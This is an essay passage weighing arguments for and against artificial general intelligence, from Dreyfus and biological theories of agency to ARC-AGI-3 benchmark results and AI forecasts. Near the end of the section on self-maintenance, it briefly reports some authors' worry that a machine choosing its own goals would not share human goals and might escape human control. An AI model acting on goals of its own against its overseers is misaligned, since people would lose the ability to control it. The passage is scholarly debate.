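The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), using an example from another philosopher, Charles Taylor. A man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that the mother of a jockey named Smith died yesterday. He knows that Smith takes such things hard, so for once he bets against the form. A computer that stored every fact about Smith would also have stored that his second cousin had become dogcatcher in another city, and it would have to work out which facts could affect the race. It would never finish checking them all, but if it skipped whole categories to save time, it would sometimes miss the fact that mattered.

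Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they never start from neutral facts. Someone trying to pick the winner of a race already sees it in terms of what could go wrong. Someone among thieves sees the bulge in a stranger's pocket as a threat without first listing everything on the street. He argued that these concerns come from having a body with needs, so people can do things that no programmed robot could, even one with wheels and mechanical hands.

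Dreyfus objected to the idea of giving a computer goals as a list of objectives, each with a number for its importance. He argued that a program needs its ends specified, whereas human needs start out vague. People feel restless without knowing what would help, and they find out what they needed only when they get it. When a man falls in love, he comes to need a particular woman, which nobody could have listed among his objectives before he met her. Much else in his life also changes in importance.

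Dreyfus's horse race example is dated. He was attacking programs that stored facts separately and applied explicit rules to them. Neural networks don't work like that, and a current language model that read both items about Smith would easily identify the death as the relevant one. The model learned from human writing what tends to upset people, so its sense of relevance arguably comes from beings with needs. But it can use that sense without having needs itself.

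Dreyfus's writing on vague needs has held up better. He also left open a possibility close to Schmidhuber's program, that a computer could start like a child, with a few fixed responses, and work its way up to intelligence. He said this was beyond the psychology and computing of his day. He was not hopeful, because research on children suggested to him that learning already requires the same abilities as mature intelligence.

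### Why things matter to a bacterium

Fifty years later, *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gave the objection a biological basis. Its argument starts from an organism's need to stay alive, so it applies to bacteria as well as people.

A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions the proteins need to fold and keep the metabolism running. Biologists call this process *autopoiesis*, or self-making. A cell that stops doing it dies, so some things are good for the cell and others are bad. A bacterium that swims toward food is acting on its own behalf, although it has no nervous system and need not be aware of anything.

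*Interrogating artificial agency*, a philosophical survey, describes a view on which a system's goals are its own because they help to keep it alive in its environment. A thermostat doesn't meet this criterion because it has no stake in the room's temperature. *The Embodied Hijack* puts large language models in the same class as thermostats, one level below bacteria, because they don't maintain a boundary of their own and have no stake in continuing to exist.

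*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies this to machines that choose among objectives without human help. Jaeger accepts that they have some autonomy, but says it serves the people who provided the objectives, the data and the computer. He adds that engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs, whereas in a cell the two can't be separated, because the genes code for the enzymes that read them.

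Jaeger defines general intelligence as a list of seven abilities, adapted from Herbert Roitblat, which includes defining and adjusting one's own goals. If only living things can do that, then no algorithm can be generally intelligent by this definition, however well it does everything else, and this is Jaeger's conclusion. Anyone who leaves this ability off the list will want a further argument that a machine without its own goals would fail at something. Roli and colleagues offer one about everyday objects.

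### The uses of a screwdriver

The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. He called these possible actions affordances, and they depend on the animal as much as on the object. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, give the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

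Roli and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver, which is made for tightening screws but can also open a can of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab someone. They argue that nobody can know all its uses in advance, since new goals and situations keep producing more, but they don't claim that the uses are infinite.

They add that you cannot deduce one use of an object from another. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or the chassis of a tractor, and you can crack a coconut on one of its corners. If you know only that it works as a paperweight, you know that it is heavy and stays put, but not that it has the hard, sharp corners needed to crack a coconut.

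Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from categories people have given it. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, as a child can combine LEGO bricks. But a child with scissors and sticky tape can also do things with the bricks that their maker never provided for, and Roli and colleagues think no algorithm can do anything comparable. In their view, an algorithm could work out that the block can be used to break coconuts only if its programmers had told it that the block has sharp corners, that sharp corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, in which case it would not have discovered anything.

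The argument moves too quickly from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A robot doesn't need a list of uses, because it can search through movements. Suppose a robot hand has ten joints with 100 positions each, and resets all of them ten times a second. In one minute it chooses a position 6,000 times, so the number of possible one-minute routines is

100⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹²⁰⁰⁰

A short program could generate every sequence of movements that a robot hand could complete in a minute. The list would include every use of a screwdriver that the hand could complete in that time, even uses no person has thought of. Roli and colleagues could fairly answer that the list contains movements, not uses, because a movement becomes a use only when it serves a goal. But the robot can recognize success if it has a test for it, such as whether a coconut is open.

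The real difficulty is time, because no computer could get through 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ routines. It would need a good way of guessing which ones to try. This does not show that algorithms cannot find uses.

### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues also discuss guessing, using the example of a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to work with. By moving about at random, it might bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp, and that it can be pushed to the left. It isn't clear how the robot would know that the sharpness will help and the pushing won't. If the solution takes several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot has no score to improve and depends on what they call "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

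This is a good argument about a robot that works only on coconuts. Walkers that trained directly on POET's hardest courses got stuck in much the same way, but POET had solved those courses by transferring skills learned on other courses. Similarly, a robot that had spent weeks dropping, hitting and pushing things for no particular reason might already have learned that hard corners dent softer objects. Roli and colleagues note that crows and chimpanzees solve puzzles of this sort. These animals also have to discover the useful property somehow, and saying that they do it by "semiosis", or making meaning, does not explain how.

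The paper's own comparison with mathematics further weakens its argument about practice. Roli and colleagues liken their result to Gödel's theorem, but they note that the statements number theory can't prove or disprove hardly ever matter to working mathematicians. They also say that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behavior it missed, although the process never ends. An engineer could accept that limit, since people don't think of every use of a screwdriver either.

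In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) shift the argument from solving a problem to the earlier step of deciding what the problem is. They contrast a "small world", such as chess, where the rules determine what can matter, with the large world that organisms live in. Before you can search for the best dinner plan, for example, you have to decide what to consider, such as the contents of the fridge but not the color of the neighbor's car. If you make that decision by another search, that search also needs limits, and so on forever. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms tell what is relevant.

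But a regress like this ends as soon as something narrows the options without a search. Babies, for example, are born inclined to look at faces, so they don't have to work out that faces are worth looking at. A learning machine also starts with inclinations, called its inductive bias, and can reframe a problem when it keeps failing. Jaeger and colleagues would reply, correctly, that a programmer supplied the machine's first frame, which brings the dispute back to where the machine's standards come from.

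### The charge against curious machines

Skeptics argue that a curious machine picks its own subgoals but ranks them by an objective that people wrote. The robot arm in CURIOUS chose when to practice pushing blocks and when to practice lifting them, but its designers made it favor whichever task its success rate was changing fastest on. Roli and colleagues anticipated this kind of machine, writing that even a reward not tied to any particular task is "the result of an imposed external choice".

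Letting a machine rewrite its objective wouldn't by itself show that its goals are its own. The machine would need a standard for choosing between the old objective and a new one, and people would have written that standard too.

The charge is correct as a description. Even the island agents, which had no written score, got their tendencies from a company's training. But the skeptics still have to show that any of this prevents a machine from being generally intelligent.

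### The reply from evolution

People didn't choose the basis on which they rank their goals either. Sigaud and colleagues describe research that traces two kinds of motivation to evolution. Hunger and sexual desire respond to the state of the body and bring direct advantages. Curiosity, which emerged later, responds to what the brain is learning, and the resulting knowledge may not become useful until long afterwards. A child can choose to take up chess, but not whether getting better at something feels good. If a machine can't have goals of its own because its objective came from outside, the same should be true of the child.

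The skeptics answer that evolution is not a designer and has no goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on theories of agency, sets out the distinction they rely on. A hammer or a thermostat gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism's purpose is internal because its parts work to maintain the system that keeps them working. On this view, whether a goal is a system's own depends on whom it serves, not where it came from.

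I think the skeptics concede more with this answer than they intend. Breeders selected the sheepdog's ancestors for their urge to herd, which served the breeders but does little for the dog's survival. Yet few people would deny that the dog itself wants to herd. So a goal can be an animal's own even if people put it there for their own benefit.

The skeptics can say that herding still belongs to the dog because the dog has to keep itself alive. Jaeger and colleagues take this view, holding that true internal motivation comes only from "precariousness", meaning that an organism will fall apart unless it keeps working to prevent it, and that any motivation an engineer installs merely mimics this. But if they are right, whether a machine has goals of its own depends on whether it has to maintain itself, and it no longer matters who wrote its objective or its code.

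It is also hard to base the goals that matter most here on self-maintenance. Jaeger admits that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves, and explains most cases by the benefit to their relatives. That explanation doesn't extend easily to someone who neglects both health and family to prove a theorem. One can say that such a goal grew out of older drives that did serve survival, but a curious machine's goals also grow out of something simpler.

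### Uses that nobody planned

Cloos and colleagues report that some of the island agents discovered how to throw higher by jumping first, which their designers had missed. This should not happen if machines can only rearrange what their designers put in.

Roli and colleagues reply that chess programs surprise people too, but only because people can't follow all the steps, and the moves still follow from the program. They say the same about Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve. The organisms can start to feed on a new resource only because the programmers made it a possible food when they set up the simulation. Likewise, the rule that made high throws possible was already in the island's code.

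People would fail this standard too. The laws of physics made it possible to crack coconuts on engine blocks before anyone tried it, but doing so still counts as a discovery. The programmers wrote the rule for throwing into the island's code, not into the agents, so the agents had to discover it by experiment. The objection is even weaker for a robot in the physical world, because no programmer wrote the world it explores.

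*Emergence of Organisms*, by two of the same authors, contains a case against their own view. Roli and Kauffman imagine robots that sweep a floor with bumps near the charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it reaches the sockets sooner. If robots could inherit such a dent, selection would spread it, even though nobody had foreseen its use and nothing in the robot's program represented it. A robot that remembers what has worked could find such uses within its own lifetime.

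Roli and colleagues also claim that a machine only turns inputs into outputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its own internal organization. A LessWrong commenter, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that "historicity of internal organization" sounds like an obscure way of saying memory, and that language models have gigabytes of it in their weights. The reply is sound on this point, because two island agents in the same spot would act differently if their notes differed. To exclude these agents, Roli and colleagues would have to mean the history of something that maintains itself, which is the same requirement as before.

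### Work on command

A machine may not need goals of its own to be generally intelligent. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence as "work on command", nearly the opposite of Jaeger's definition. Steunebrink had earlier worked on the PowerPlay experiments in Schmidhuber's laboratory, so even a builder of self-directed machines can treat self-chosen goals as optional.

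Jaeger and colleagues object that something that wants nothing "cannot realize what is relevant for you". Relevance does depend on a goal, but the goal can belong to somebody else, as the words "for you" suggest. A doctor can judge well what is relevant to a patient's recovery, and a lawyer what is relevant to a client's case, even if they dislike the person.

The skeptics could say that the doctor learned to judge relevance by first having needs, and that no one could learn it otherwise. This may be true of doctors, but for machines it's a prediction, and language models are some evidence against it because they pick out relevant facts without ever having had needs such as hunger.

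*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, emphasizes judging which problem is worth solving in the first place. This is a stronger objection, because an employer who gives commands has already made that judgment, and a machine that always needed an employer would lack something that people have. But the judgment comes in degrees. A research assistant told to "find out why these patients relapse" still has to come up with most of the worthwhile questions.

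Other skeptics accept that a machine could behave as if it had goals. *From Maps to Metabolism*, a 2026 critique, revives Nasuto and Bishop's criticism of "tin-can robotics", the hope that a robot with enough sensors and skills would become a real agent. They imagined a zombie mouse, which avoids predators and looks for food exactly as a mouse does but has no inner life. According to the paper, the mouse would really behave this way but would not be a real agent. Even if that is right, an artificial person of the same sort could do all the cognitive work that people do, and would therefore be an AGI in the ordinary sense.

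*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) uses the word "mimicry" in its title but warns that it can beg the question, because calling behavior mimicry assumes that nothing more is going on. The paper adds that a system that mimics an ability might be more useful than one that has it.

### Three standards for a goal of one's own

It would help if one could simply look inside a machine and see whether it has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can do this without first assuming what a goal is. Researchers who watch behavior depend on their formal definition of goals and agents, and those who examine a model's internal states depend on what they take the states to mean. The skeptics and the builders assume different things, and at least three standards are in play:

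1. Novel goals. The system produces goals while running that nobody gave it.
2. Revisable objectives. The system can change the standard by which it ranks its goals.
3. Goals grounded in self-maintenance. The system's goals matter to it because it would cease to exist if it didn't keep itself going.

Existing systems produce novel goals. PowerPlay did so in 2012 with its tasks on a photograph, and the island agents do it with much more variety. How novel the goals are depends on who is judging. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended process as one that keeps producing things an observer considers new, over an infinite horizon. The island's designers already knew about bowling, although it was new to the island. A thirty-hour experiment also cannot show that the novelty would never run out.

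Machines have so far been able to revise their own objectives only in part. EURISKO could rewrite the heuristics that judged its other heuristics, but not the part of the program that Lenat had protected from changes. The island agents took up and dropped projects without any fixed score, but they couldn't change the weights that made some projects attractive to them. People also have only partial control over their objectives. They can take a vow of chastity or learn to like olives, but they can't decide to enjoy a toothache. Dreyfus's man in love didn't choose the change in his objectives.

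No AI system in use maintains itself the way a cell does. A robot that returns to its charger replaces its energy but not its parts. Simulations come closer. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* studies patterns on a grid whose cells follow simple local rules. It describes self-maintenance as a structure's ability to change how it interacts with its surroundings to stay intact, and a pattern in a computer can do this. *Generative models of living development* allows that synthetic systems can show an "agency-like organization" that includes self-maintenance, and leaves open whether any could have a first-person perspective. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-making and that this has been known since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. He denies that the imitation is alive, because the computer running it would work just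 as well without it.

### Does general intelligence need self-maintenance?

Self-maintenance is not enough for general intelligence, since bacteria have it. Some skeptics argue that it is necessary, because only a being with something to lose can tell what matters. Their evidence is that every generally intelligent being so far has been alive. But these beings also all had ancestors and were made largely of water, so the pattern alone doesn't show which of their features an engineer must copy.

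A better test would be to look for a kind of cognitive work at which machines with no stake in their own survival keep failing, even as they improve at everything else. The most likely candidate is work in which nobody has said what the problem is. If machines stayed poor at it for decades while their other abilities grew, the skeptics' claim would be much more credible. The skeptics haven't yet described such a task precisely enough for anyone to run the test.

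The skeptics also concede most of what builders want. Roli and colleagues write that powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may still be possible, and Jaeger expects machines to outdo people at some particular cognitive tasks. Roli and colleagues also acknowledge a serious objection: nobody may be able to tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That gives biologists a good reason to adopt the account, but it doesn't identify any task an imitation couldn't do.

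Even if general intelligence did require self-maintenance, AGI would not be impossible in practice. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory, and Roli and colleagues suggest building robots from living cells. They are not sure that anyone should want to build such machines. They write that a machine that really chose its own goals would by definition not share ours, and that people might be unable to control it.

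## Whether self-directed learning leads to general intelligence

Even if a machine's goals can be its own in every sense that matters, which the skeptics deny, the machine might keep inventing and mastering tasks indefinitely without becoming generally intelligent. PowerPlay, for example, could have gone on finding new ways to look at its photograph of Lugano. The builders must therefore also argue that this way of learning leads to AGI.

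### Output that stays new and learnable

A group at Google DeepMind made the boldest case. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from a definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, and an observer tries to predict each one from those before it. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error on artifact *T* after studying the first *t* artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

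- **Novelty.** However many artifacts the observer has studied, and whichever later one you pick, an even less predictable one comes after it. In symbols, for every *t* and every *T* > *t* there is a *T*′ > *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability.** Studying more of the series always helps with what comes later. In symbols, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Suppose an engineering student who has studied ten designs predicts the eleventh with an error of 0.2 and the fiftieth with an error of 0.6. After the student has studied forty designs, the error on the fiftieth falls to 0.3. The designs meet the novelty condition because the later one was harder to predict, and the learnability condition because studying more designs reduced the error. Television static fails the novelty condition, because once an observer has learned that the picture is random, later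 pictures are no less predictable than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

The novelty condition is weaker than it looks because it requires the error to keep rising but sets no minimum increase. A system whose surprises grew by ever smaller amounts would meet it.

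Hughes and his colleagues argue that a superhuman machine could, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person, which must include making discoveries. They add that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, because an observer who has learned the patterns in that data will find nothing new in the model's output. They expected progress from larger models and more passive data to level off soon, and thought that "only a few remaining steps" might separate existing models from open-ended ones.

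If this argument is right, open-endedness is necessary for superhuman intelligence, but clearly not sufficient. Its proponents count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players, who kept learning from its moves and kept losing to it. Yet AlphaGo could only play Go. The argument also concerns machines that surpass people, whereas an AGI only has to match them, and most people make no discoveries on most days.

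### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by considering the supply of data. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used most of the human data that can improve a strong model, or soon will, and that this data cannot contain theorems and technologies nobody has discovered yet. They conclude that to go further, a machine has to generate its own data by acting and observing the results.

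The builders' main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more with feedback from a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. Developers often train chatbots on the opinions of people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A chatbot trained this way can't discover a better strategy if the judges underrate it. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as a student's exam results rather than an expert's opinion of the lesson. They imagine an agent that had learned to reason from people who lived a thousand years ago. It would have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and only experiments could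 have led it to better explanations.

This is a good argument that there is a limit to what pure imitation can achieve. It supports Schmidhuber less than it seems to, though, because the agents in the essay learn from their own experience but mostly don't choose what to learn. Most of their goals come from users, who want to become fitter or learn Spanish.

Silver and Sutton also admit that earlier reinforcement learning, which produced champions at chess, Go and poker, never moved beyond simulators with exact rewards to the real world, where rewards are many and vague. They expect agents that can operate computers and learn from signals such as heart rates, profits and exam scores to succeed there. AlphaProof is weak evidence for this, because a proof checker can evaluate every attempt perfectly, which is possible for very few other tasks.

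### Learners on their own

In Schmidhuber's account, babies learn rather little from their parents, but some builders of self-directed agents think this is wrong. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, point out that people clap to encourage one another, try to finish college and learn the piano because other people do. They concede that nobody can expect an agent learning in isolation to find goals that people care about, or to start an open-ended process of learning skills by itself.

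The second half of that concession is more damaging, because a machine could be highly intelligent even if its goals interested nobody, but not if its learning never made much progress.

Their remedy was to use ChatGPT as a crude stand-in for human culture. The agent worked in a text-based kitchen, with 143 possible actions and 25 steps per episode. It had no list of goals and began by acting at random. After each episode, the language model described up to ten things the agent had just achieved, and these became goals it could practice. After 4,000 episodes, the model also began to suggest bigger goals, each made of two to four smaller ones the agent had already reached. The model also judged whether the agent had succeeded. The agent mastered a wide variety of goals without anyone writing a reward for any particular one. But it always started in exactly the same kitchen, and the researchers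 were not trying to show that its skills would work in another.

Systems with far more tasks available have also stalled. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA, DeepMind's agent for unfamiliar three-dimensional games, could train on 25 billion task variants, but that the novelty still began to level off after about a month of training. Enlarging either the network or the set of tasks helped, so the size of each had been a limit. POET has to stop once its walkers can cross every terrain its format can express. EURISKO stalled because most changes to its longer rules broke them.

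A richer environment lets a self-directed learner make progress for longer, but also makes it more likely to pursue things that don't matter. Hughes and his colleagues warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics may spend its time on obscure theorems. So far, human writing has been the best guide to what is worth pursuing. Schmidhuber could give his machine a library of it without abandoning his principles. Human children don't grow up in isolation, so it would be odd to require that of a machine. But using the library would weaken his contrast between machines that set their own goals and machines that learn from people.

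### When self-generated training stops helping

*Absolute Zero* showed that a language model can improve by practicing on problems it writes itself. There is much less evidence about where these gains stop. The most useful evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report on a series of tests of general intelligence.

The two earlier tests in the series used colored grids. The solver saw a few example grids before and after a change, worked out the rule and applied it to a new grid. The report explains how a developer could master such a test without making a model much more intelligent in general. The developer asks the model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this for millions of puzzles. Almost any puzzle in the real test will then resemble one the model has practiced.

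The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colors without being given the code. That shows Gemini had been trained on puzzles from the test, but not that Gemini or any other model had written extra ones.

Scores on the grid puzzles had risen sharply by early 2026, yet in March the leading models scored below 1% on the foundation's new test, which consists of games. If the foundation is right about the practice, then it covered the grid puzzles very thoroughly but helped little with the games. Absolute Zero's large gain in math from practice on code suggests that practice can carry over, but math and code are closely related. Human text is full of both, and a computer can check the answers in both.

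According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that reason step by step can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. The second condition fits the record of self-generated training well. The paper adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the field. This seems exaggerated, since a clever adult who has never studied chemistry will reason badly about reactions.

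### Games without instructions

The new test comes closer than any earlier one to measuring what Schmidhuber's machines are supposed to be good at. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves until the player acts. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, half of them for testing commercial models.

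Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person would not solve all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because the foundation regards intelligence as efficiency in learning. For each level the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that takes *a* actions scores

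(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap that limits the credit for beating people. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

At first the models did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts from the spring of 2026 and found models that dropped correct hypotheses or kept wrong ones. Part of the problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long. It then solved all six levels of a game in which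 no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

ARC Prize now reports separate scores for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, software from the model's maker also preserves its hidden reasoning. The table combines figures from the launch report and the May analysis with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

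| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage in the standard setup. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the higher scores from preserving a model's reasoning are arguably the fairer comparison. Preserving reasoning is very different from building software around particular games. One program of that kind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

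Within eight months, models went from almost complete failure to a perfect score. But the games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite end. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the system impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks outside the test. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how it works, which makes it hard to know what produced the improvement.

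The test is also less about self-chosen goals than it appears. ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures, but the instructions at launch told the model that it was playing a game and had to win. The model had to discover a goal that a designer had hidden, and an agent that ignored the exit to pursue a goal of its own would score zero.

### Human text or self-invented experiments

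The developers of the models in the table trained them first on an enormous amount of human text, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks mostly chosen by people, rather than letting them learn through their own curiosity as a baby does. In July 2024, Schmidhuber said in an interview with 田 (2024), *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that the scaling of present language models "has little to do with AGI", explaining that a baby doesn't learn by downloading the web.

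His full sentence specified AGI "that learns like humans learn", and with that qualification it's still defensible. But the approach he dismissed has clearly produced the more general machines so far. It has led to systems that can each discuss law, write software and work out an unfamiliar game, and nothing from the laboratories working on self-directed learning comes close.

He could answer that the gains didn't come from scaling up imitation. The ARC-AGI-3 report supports him. It says that language models without extra training or time for reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, even on the first test in the series, which dates from 2019. Scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering, an ability that developers strengthen by training them through trial and error. He could also point out that the successful models improve a world model by experiment. In one setup,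 ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, others to model fights and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it then observed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running on a single graphics card. The agent uses an openly available language model and needed no reward for curiosity. It tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, then records in its files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It has "no learned exploration policy", and nobody trained its weights on the test games. Frieder did improve the weights for one of the entries by reinforcement learning, and a person designed the routine of testing and note-taking. Still, it looks as if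 a model can learn much of how to run sensible experiments from the writings of people who have run them.

Schmidhuber was therefore right that experiments are important, but probably wrong that a machine has to learn to invent them from scratch. Hughes and colleagues had already proposed combining the two approaches, using language models to suggest what is interesting and open-ended search to go beyond what people have written. Self-chosen goals may matter most once a system has gone that far and has no human example to follow. None of the systems in the table shows that they are needed before then.

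### How much experience a learner needs

People learn from far less experience than machines do, and some skeptics think this shows that AI research is taking the wrong approach. The clearest current version of the objection is the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. Sutton makes a related point with a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys. According to the National University of Singapore, he says that people generate new knowledge through experience and that language models still can't.

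For new games, the objection no longer holds. When GPT-6 Astra could preserve its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

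The human players did learn from far less before the game. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read one trillion. The human players had lived a few decades at most. They also cost less. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

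This inefficiency is a weak argument that AGI can't be built. A developer can train a model once and copy it as often as needed, whereas each person has to be educated separately. The inefficiency matters more where no record exists for a machine to read and each new piece of experience is slow or expensive to get. Learning how a drug affects people over ten years takes ten years, for example, and a model can't make up for missing trials by reading unrelated text.

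Choosing experiments well would help a learner most in such cases, because it would need fewer experiments. Curiosity-driven machines have not yet been shown to do this outside small environments. Unlike the language models, Schmidhuber's humanoid robot had no prior knowledge it could use to decide which moves to skip.

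## What past predictions and recent results show

People have been predicting what machines will and won't do since the 1950s, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check. Skeptics often cite promises that failed, while their opponents cite feats that skeptics once thought were out of reach.

### Two failures from the early years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped found AI research, gave a talk to operations researchers, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published early in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", and that one would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also expected a computer to write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In 1965 Simon predicted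 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work people could do.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. It is harder to date when a computer first proved an important theorem, because people disagree about which theorems are important. A program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. The predicted machine that could do any human work had not been built by 1985.

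Hubert Dreyfus made fun of these forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Herbert Simon's chess program, and he wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which delighted AI researchers. His claim was about the programs of 1965, but people still tell the story as if he had said that no computer would ever beat him. He complained afterwards that his critics had turned a report into a prediction.

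Dreyfus made a riskier claim about chess. He argued that good players "zero in" on the part of the board that matters instead of counting out one line of moves after another. He also argued that a program that can only count soon has too many moves to consider. He was right about people, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second, without seeing the board as he did.

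Herbert Simon was wrong mostly about dates. Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a machine would need whatever people use, and his mistake matters more here because several arguments for impossibility have the same form. Landgrebe and Smith argue from the complexity of the human organism, and Jaeger argues from the needs of living things. They may still be right, but the chess example is a good reason to ask them why a machine would have to work the same way.

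### Forecasts since 2024

Unlike Herbert Simon's, most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says you'd have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

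| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
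| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. The researchers answered in December 2024, and less than two years later OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

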